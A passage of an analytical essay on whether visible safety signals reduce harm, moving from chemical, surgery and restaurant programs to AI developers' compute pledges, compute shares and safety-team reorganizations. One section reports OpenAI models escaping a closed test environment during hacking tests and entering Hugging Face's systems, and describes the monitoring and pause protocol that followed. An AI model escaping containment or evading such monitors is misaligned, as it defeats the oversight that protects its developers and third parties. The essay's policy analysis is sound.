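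Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem by predicting each company's membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. A draft of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from New Jersey regulators might persuade Dow to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the early program did not reduce pollution, and weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

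Members could still report real progress, because the whole industry was improving. Its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Such a figure cannot show what the program contributed without a comparison with non-members.

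The record on accidents may be better. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite earlier research in which members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001, but they found no such advantage in their own data for 1995 to 2010. If the early difference was real, it may be because an explosion is very expensive for the plant's owner, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

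### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care wanted independent checks. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers, but these did not look for violations of regulations. In 1998 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, asked members for information that the program required them to share. According to Li and colleagues, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide it. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

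*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the introduction of third-party certification. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, it found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

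The audit criteria probably explain part of this. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require emissions to be below any particular level. Certification also had less to add by 2002, when government rules covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

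These results do not rule out a small benefit. Members knew about the audits three years in advance, so some may have improved early. A comparison of the years before and after 2005 would miss part of that improvement. Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modeled its audits, reduced pollution more than other plants. The certified plants had volunteered, though, so they may have been more ready to improve than companies that needed a certificate to stay in their trade association.

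### Report cards for heart surgeons

Deaths are a much more direct measure of harm than management practices. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that year. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look worse. Early studies, nearly all from New York, reported dramatic improvements in the quality of care.

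However, a surgeon who examines a patient can notice dangers that are missing from the state's records. Suppose that 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones need the operation, and that the records do not distinguish between them. Surgery lowers the risk of death from 2 to 1 percent for a mild case and from 20 to 10 percent for a severe one. A surgeon who operates on all 100 patients can expect 2.8 deaths and a published death rate of 2.8 percent. If the surgeon turns away the severe cases, the expected published rate falls to 1 percent, but expected deaths among the 100 patients rise to 4.8, including 4 among those turned away.

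Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by studying patients whom surgeons had not selected. They used national records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, on all elderly patients who entered a hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A report card can influence who gets a bypass but has little effect on who has a heart attack. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

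Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards increased the number of bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients toward healthier ones. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sicker patients. One benefit, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, NBER's digest of the study, was that a larger proportion of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. The researchers concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits, at least in the short run.

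Doctors' accounts fit this conclusion. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Fifty-nine percent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The study's most serious weakness is that only two states published such report cards, so any other change in heart care specific to New York or Pennsylvania in those years could distort the result. The data also end in 1994, too soon to show whether hospitals with poor ratings eventually improved.

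### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants, but in 1998 it began requiring them to display their grades in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They estimated that revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell 1 percent at those with a C, according to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

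Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by 20 percent. They argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole reduction, so the restaurants themselves must have become safer. For years this was a leading example of a simple public rating that prevented harm.

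Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the 20 percent reduction using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that medical providers must report to the authorities. The reduction did not hold up. One complication was the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which hit Southern California. Because only one county was graded, such an outbreak can badly distort the comparison. If an outbreak raises illness before a program starts, the return to normal afterwards looks like a benefit of the program.

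The grades could still have a modest benefit that the data don't show, because most people with food poisoning never go to a hospital or appear in official statistics. But the rise in A grades is no longer good evidence of less illness. Restaurants may have fixed problems that lose them points but rarely make anyone sick, or inspectors may have become more lenient.

### Checks, penalties and the choice of measure

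None of these programs clearly succeeded, so they are better evidence of what is insufficient than of what works. They differed in who did the checking, what a poor performer could lose, and how closely the visible measure tracked the actual harm.

| Program | Who checked | What poor performers risked | What outsiders could see | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | Membership | Pollution no lower, perhaps higher; possibly fewer accidents |
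| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | Loss of membership | A certified management system | No measurable change |
| Surgery report cards | State agencies | Reputation and patients | Death rate among patients who had surgery | Worse outcomes for sicker patients in the short run |
| Hygiene grades | County inspectors | Customers | A letter in the window | No reliable reduction in illness |

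King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrasted the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the nuclear power industry, where a regulator that could shut down plants backed up the industry's own reviews. Their conclusion fits the early years of Responsible Care, when companies risked little by doing nothing. But surgeons and restaurants also faced informed outsiders and had a lot to lose, and the results were still disappointing.

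Those two cases suggest that the penalty largely determines how strongly people respond, while the measure determines whether the response does any good. Surgeons changed whom they operated on and restaurants raised their scores within a few years, whereas members of Responsible Care cut their emissions no faster than companies outside the program. A strong penalty attached to a poor measure can be worse than no penalty, as the multitask model predicts.

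Outside checks make a measure harder to fake, but they can't make it a better guide to harm. An auditor can correctly confirm that a chemical company has a system for setting goals even if its emissions are high. Certification would probably have mattered more if the auditors had compared each plant's emissions with a limit.

Even a measure of the harm itself can fail if it leaves out some of the people at risk. The surgery report cards counted deaths only among patients who had the operation, so if a surgeon refused a patient who then died, the death was not counted. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a rate of harmful behavior in its public products could lower that rate without making any system safer, by moving risky uses to internal systems that the rate does not cover.

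### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Responsible Care is the closest parallel to AI. Companies that shared a reputation wrote their own rules, which specified practices rather than results, and assessed their own compliance. Its record gives reason to doubt that such voluntary rules lower risk by themselves, especially when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The accident figures give some reason for hope about AI failures that would be expensive for the developer, such as the theft of its most valuable model.

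The estimate of $15 per dollar can't be applied to AI developers, because it depends on what American floods and storms cost and how much of that damage defenses could prevent. Nobody has a comparable figure for internal monitoring at an AI company, so voters' neglect of a very good investment doesn't show that AI developers neglect an equally good one.

All these studies relied on outcome data, which AI mostly lacks. Healy and Malhotra based their damage estimate on more than 9,000 observations of counties over time. King and Lenox had ten years of legally required reports from thousands of factories, and noted that a study like theirs would be nearly impossible in many other industries. They chose to measure emissions partly because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. AI has no equally well-established measure of everyday performance that outsiders can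 use instead of counting catastrophes.

Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen is a poor way to judge safety work. Suppose six leading developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is about 55 percent. If better safety work halved the yearly risk, that chance would be about 74 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is more likely than not in both cases, so it would be only weak evidence that the safety work had succeeded.

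The belief that restaurant hygiene grades had cut food poisoning by a fifth lasted sixteen years, even though hospital records and neighboring counties were available for comparison. No similar records exist for testing whether a visible AI safety measure prevents catastrophes.

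## What do compute pledges and compute shares tell outsiders?

Outsiders have no record of harm to consult, so they often judge an AI developer by what it puts into safety work. Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to count. It costs a great deal, a few managers decide how to divide it, and a single percentage can describe the split. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But the percentage means little unless outsiders know which compute the developer counted as safety work and which total it divided by.

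### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It described the team as its main bet in basic research on the problem and said that many other teams would contribute.

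The pledge looked like a costly signal, because chips that run long-term safety research cannot train or serve products at the same time. But its wording did not make clear how much compute OpenAI had promised, when it would provide it or who would receive it. "Secured to date" seems to exclude anything OpenAI bought later, though it could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

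The differences are large. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year after the pledge and that its capacity doubled every year after that, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of everything as capacity grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
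| 20 percent of the July 2023 level every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 level every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge requires fifteen times as much compute as the least generous, and many people assumed the most generous. When US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in 2024, they described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources and left out the words "secured to date".

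In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, about six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. They said that its quarterly budget provided far less and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said that the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The sources, all anonymous, disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said that it got worse after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike, who was in a position to know, wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

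In April 2026 the New Yorker put the actual figure at 1 to 2 percent. How much compute that represents depends on the total it refers to. In the example above, 2 percent of all compute in the second year would be 4 units, or 4 percent of the July 2023 level. That would be far below 20 percent but close to the third row of the table.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they stressed rigorous testing of the models under development. OpenAI told the senators in 2024 that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said it was still upholding the commitment, which had always covered safety work across the company.

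The announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it described the purpose as controlling superintelligent systems, while the answer to the senators referred to AI safety in general. General safety work could include teaching today's chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, which a company selling chatbots would do anyway. OpenAI's statement also didn't say how much compute the company had used so far.

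Together, the accounts from Kahn's sources and Leike are good evidence that the team did not get what its members expected. Whether OpenAI broke its literal promise is much harder to judge, because on the last reading in the table it has until July 2027 to provide most of the compute. The pledge was therefore not a legible commitment. It also bound OpenAI only weakly, because the company gained attention from it in July 2023 but would have to give up the compute later, in budget meetings that outsiders could not see.

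### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic instead published a measurement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Safety received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

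Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its total safety effort. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), includes this caveat and gives the dates of the week as July 13 to 20. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators check them.

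The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower. Gan infers from the company's registration statement, a filing for investors, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development used 60 percent of all compute, safety's share of the total would be 3.6 percent.

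A single week can also be unusual, because companies train models in large runs. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety, and a big training run adds 50 units one week. Safety's share falls from 6 to 4 percent, although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

Growth also makes comparisons over longer periods difficult. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. A safety budget that doubled over that year would have paid for more experiments, but its share of this spending would have halved. Outsiders who saw only the share would think safety work had shrunk. Yet even a doubled budget might be too small if the new models were much more dangerous.

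According to the registration statement, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its ordinary accounts therefore do not separate safety from other research, and someone has to label the work afterward. The 6 percent figure is still more informative than OpenAI's pledge because it describes actual use over a stated period. It is also modest, and a company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish it.

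### A second 20 percent at OpenAI

In August 2026, 20 percent appeared again in an OpenAI safety announcement, but with a different meaning. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment during tests of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then found early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

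OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

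OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) it monitors. The requirement covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

If the monitored work took 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring would add 6. Even if the monitored work took all 100, monitoring would add 20, which is a sixth of the new total of 120. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* nevertheless describes the monitoring as using a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

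The monitoring overhead therefore does not show that OpenAI has now kept its 2023 pledge. The pledge was for research into controlling future systems, and it covered an amount of compute fixed in 2023. The overhead is the compute used to monitor current systems, and it grows as OpenAI does more work that needs monitoring. If OpenAI invented a detector that caught just as much with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10 percent with no loss of safety.

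The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. If Astra-class models had been using 22.5 percent of the chips beforehand, the total would not have changed. OpenAI may have lowered its risk by moving work away from its most dangerous model, but outsiders could not conclude from the 59.2 percent fall alone that it was using less compute.

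### Four safety shares from one disclosure

Better disclosure would help with some of these problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log everything they run on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The main aim is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

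| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

A company with these numbers could state its "safety share" in at least four ways:

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Result |
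|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All research (68) | 6% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All research and classifiers (72) | 11% |

All four percentages are arithmetically correct, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest. A company that reported 11 percent would seem to care more about safety than one that reported 4 percent, even if the two companies were identical. Anthropic's 6 percent is most like the figure in the second row, because it is a share of research and development compute.

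Dean and Larsen define "other research" as research that does very little to advance capabilities, which creates a further problem with treating it as safety research. A study of how customers use a chatbot at work could qualify, even if it had nothing to do with safety. Their capabilities category includes any work that makes models more powerful, even if it also makes them safer. Training a model to report its own mistakes might belong there, because a model that detects its mistakes is also more useful. The true share of safety research could therefore be above or below 4 percent. These definitions suit verifying a slowdown, where the danger is that a company hides capabilities research under another name.

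### Relabeling and work done elsewhere

If regulators or scorecards rewarded a high safety share, companies could raise theirs most easily by changing the labels. Suppose the company in the example relabels 6 of its 64 units of capabilities research as safety research. Its safety share rises from 4 to 10 percent of all compute, or from 6 to 15 percent of research compute, even though its researchers do the same work as before. Many projects make models both safer and more capable, and a team that must choose one label may sincerely choose the one its managers prefer.

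Outsourcing has a similar effect. If the company paid another firm to do 30 units of its capabilities research and gave up the chips it no longer needed, its own research compute would fall from 68 units to 38. The same 4 units of other research would then be 10.5 percent of the research total. The company could also have the outside firm generate training data, or train its next model on material from its work for customers. Dean and Larsen single out external compute and misclassification as ways companies could satisfy the measure without intending to deceive anyone.

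Dean and Larsen propose that a company log each research job, recording who ran it, what chips, code and data it used, and which other jobs it started. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. The published report would include an estimated error rate and explicit statements that the company had not moved capabilities work elsewhere or mislabeled it. They would first put the report in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements would have more serious legal consequences.

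The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, selected at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute reported outside capabilities were mislabeled, the chance of selecting at least one mislabeled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth were mislabeled, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research from the company's own short description.

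Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough for companies with a lot to gain from cheating, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even in those cases. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the method could verify the change in their main example, where capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But it would be too imprecise to verify a safety share of 4 percent, because the possible error would be larger than the share.

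### A floor of 25 percent

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government could require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving about 5 percent for capabilities. Companies could also give safety compute to outside nonprofits. The 25 percent would be more than four times Anthropic's 6 percent, which covers only research and development. No such rule currently exists. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

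One argument for requiring a high minimum share of compute for safety is that slowing capabilities research frees a great deal of compute, which some safety approaches can use for large experiments or better monitoring of running systems. A legal minimum would also prevent any company from falling behind its rivals by being the only one to give up chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. It therefore proposes that compute count toward a safety research minimum only if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5 percent of compute, so that little harm would result even if companies misused all of it, and would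 rise if the research seemed useful.

Counting only published safety research would address relabeling but would reward visible work over hidden work. A company would not want to publish experiments that used its most advanced code, so it might do its counted research on older or simpler systems. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that too much transparency could make the research less relevant. Some of the most valuable work, such as finding weaknesses in the company's own defenses, might never qualify. The group suggests instead that auditors verify unpublished safety research and estimate how much it also advances capabilities. That would include hidden work, but the auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

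### What a fixed share achieves in Gan's model

Gan's model illustrates how much difference a larger share of compute for safety research could make. It covers one company's progress from the point where AI can do all of its coding to the point where AI surpasses top experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 75 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results depend on those assumptions and are not forecasts.

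Safety research in the model builds up knowledge, and more knowledge reduces all later danger. With a safety share of *s* percent, the company learns at a speed of

½ + ½√(s/5),

where 1 is the speed at a share of 5 percent. The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying how existing products behave. Because of the square root, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent increases the speed by only about a fifth.

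In the following cases, the extra safety compute comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers, so capabilities research continues at the same pace. The learning speeds and the 30.7 percent share follow from Gan's equations.

| Safety share | Learning speed | Customer services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 1.00 | None | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 1.36 | 11.5% | 57.7% |
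| Over a third at first, then falling to 5% | Varies | 11.5% | 51.0% |
| 30.7% throughout | 1.74 | 34.5% | 40.9% |

For the same loss to customers, the company does better to devote a large share of its compute to safety at the start than to keep a constant share. Safety knowledge gained early has more time to reduce danger, and using compute for safety early takes less from customers because the company still has few chips and weaker models. The safety share has fallen to 5 percent by the time the models are halfway to their final level of ability. An outsider who compared companies' shares after that point would rank this company below one with a constant 14.8 percent, even though this company's overall risk is lower. A pledge that specified a total amount and a schedule would prevent this mistake.

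The advantage of early spending depends on how well early research holds up. In Gan's main case, safety knowledge never goes out of date and a month of research is equally productive early or late. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the process to be especially valuable, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's result allows for this: the case for spending early weakens if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough.

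In Gan's model, a constant share fixed before anyone knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one chosen with full information, provided safety research does not also advance capabilities. Across ten such versions of the model, at the lower of the two service losses in the table, the best advance choice comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share that a fully informed regulator would pick from the same options. When safety research does advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points. The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research therefore affects which share is best, as well as whether anyone can verify it.

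Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the rule, and that the company has no aims of its own. The estimated benefits therefore apply only to a real increase in safety research. A company that reached 14.8 percent by relabeling other work as safety research would still have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in this model.

### Whether compute is the scarce input

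A larger compute share helps most if compute is safety researchers' scarcest resource. Leike's team apparently lacked compute. But after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI had to isolate risky programs from the internet, remove vulnerable shared services and restrict access to its systems. OpenAI described this as substantial engineering work, and almost none of it would show up in a compute share. Closing the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers probably depended more on someone noticing it than on extra chips.

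Suppose a safety program's output is proportional to C^¼ × L^¾, where C is compute and L is skilled labor. Raising the program's compute share from 6 to 25 percent would roughly quadruple its compute and increase output by about 41 percent. Hiring 59 percent more staff would have the same effect. Nobody has measured these exponents for a real company, and they surely differ between kinds of work. But if labor matters this much, a company under pressure to raise its compute share could make costly changes that achieve fairly little. It would also have a reason to prefer experiments that use many chips over a clever method that needs few.

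The compute share could become a better measure of total effort as AI systems do more of the research, because compute would then supply labor as well as run experiments. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网. People would still have to check the AI systems' work, and human time is limited. 凤凰网 also reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for closer examination, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

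## Do named safety teams show that safety work is being done?

If skilled people are scarcer than chips, outsiders might learn more from who works on safety than from how much compute the work uses. A named team is the easiest sign to read. It suggests that someone has a mandate to look for problems and that managers can't reassign the team's members whenever a product falls behind. Governments also value this sign, and the companies in the White House Accord have agreed to form internal safety teams. But a company can announce a team and give it no power, and safety work can continue after a team is closed.

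### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI has created and closed several teams with safety-related names since 2023. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work.

| Team | Purpose | Began | Ended | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other research teams; several people left |
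| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | October 2023 | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Existing teams, divided by subject |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | By 2024 | October 2024 | Other teams; some people left |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's stated mission | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Other teams |

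OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to its Superalignment team, which lasted ten months. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned days after Ilya Sutskever did. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organization.

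OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended with less conflict. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. A colleague who left soon afterward gave the team's dissolution as one of her reasons.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had a misleading name. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, but this team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees when OpenAI transferred them elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". An outsider counting safety teams might have given Mission Alignment the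 same weight as a team that tested models for dangerous abilities.

### The reorganization of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Zeff described the change in WIRED and quoted a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

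The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, and apparently nobody lost a job.

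The two sides therefore agreed on much of the new arrangement and argued about whether it was still a team. The word "disbanded" could hurt OpenAI however the change affected risk. Critics had a more substantive worry that, with separate owners for cyber and biological risk, nobody would notice dangers that fall between subjects or involve both. Jain could notice them if she has enough staff and information, but an organization chart doesn't show whether she does.

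Several experienced people left OpenAI at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Much of the company was changing as it prepared to go public. By August, it had reorganized nearly six times that year, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting. The departures are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI chose to cut safety in particular, though losing that much experience could have weakened safety work whatever the reason.

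Meta made a similar change earlier, in November 2023, when it broke up the Responsible AI team it had formed in 2019. Most members moved to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (2023), by The Verge, mentions an earlier report that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before it could carry out its ideas. If that is accurate, Meta had kept a visible team for four years without giving it much power, and breaking it up may have harmed safety work less than the headlines suggested.

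### Separate teams and integrated ones

People who object to closing a safety team usually fear that its members will lose their mandate and time for safety work, since a researcher who joins a product group gets a manager with a launch date to meet. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a blog commentary on OpenAI's July reorganization, argues that the reporting line matters more than the number of departures. Glaese reports to Chen, who is also responsible for producing new models, so the same executive answers for both safety and speed when they conflict.

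Economic theory gives this objection some support. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding measurable work draws effort away from other work, so it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. The employer can then reward the first strongly for results without drawing effort away from the second's work. By that reasoning, a company shouldn't ask the same engineer to meet a launch date and to look for subtle dangers, because a missed danger, unlike a missed launch date, may go unnoticed.

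Supporters of integration reply that a separate team can do excellent work that nobody uses. After Superalignment closed, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Safety researchers who help train a model can also change it while changes are still easy to make, whereas a separate team that receives the finished model a week before launch can do little except approve it or object.

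Whether safety researchers should work in a separate team or within product groups depends on the kind of work. Suppose a company has a separate team of 20 researchers who work full-time on safety but take part in only 3 of the year's 10 major release decisions. The company then moves them into its product groups, where they take part in all 10 decisions but spend 60 percent of their time on ordinary product work. Their safety work is now equivalent to that of 8 full-time researchers. That is a large loss for long-term research like Superalignment's, which needs years of uninterrupted effort and affects few immediate decisions. For checking new models before release, however, the reduced effort may well achieve more because the researchers have a say in every decision.

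Like the voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model, outsiders can't tell where a dissolved team's effort has gone. If they condemn every dissolution, companies will have a reason to keep teams that are no longer useful, or to keep only their names.

### Headcount, authority and work shipped

Headcount is the simplest evidence that could distinguish the two readings. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on AGI safety. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people seemed to be giving up individually, and that some who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. His count left out other OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its existing models.

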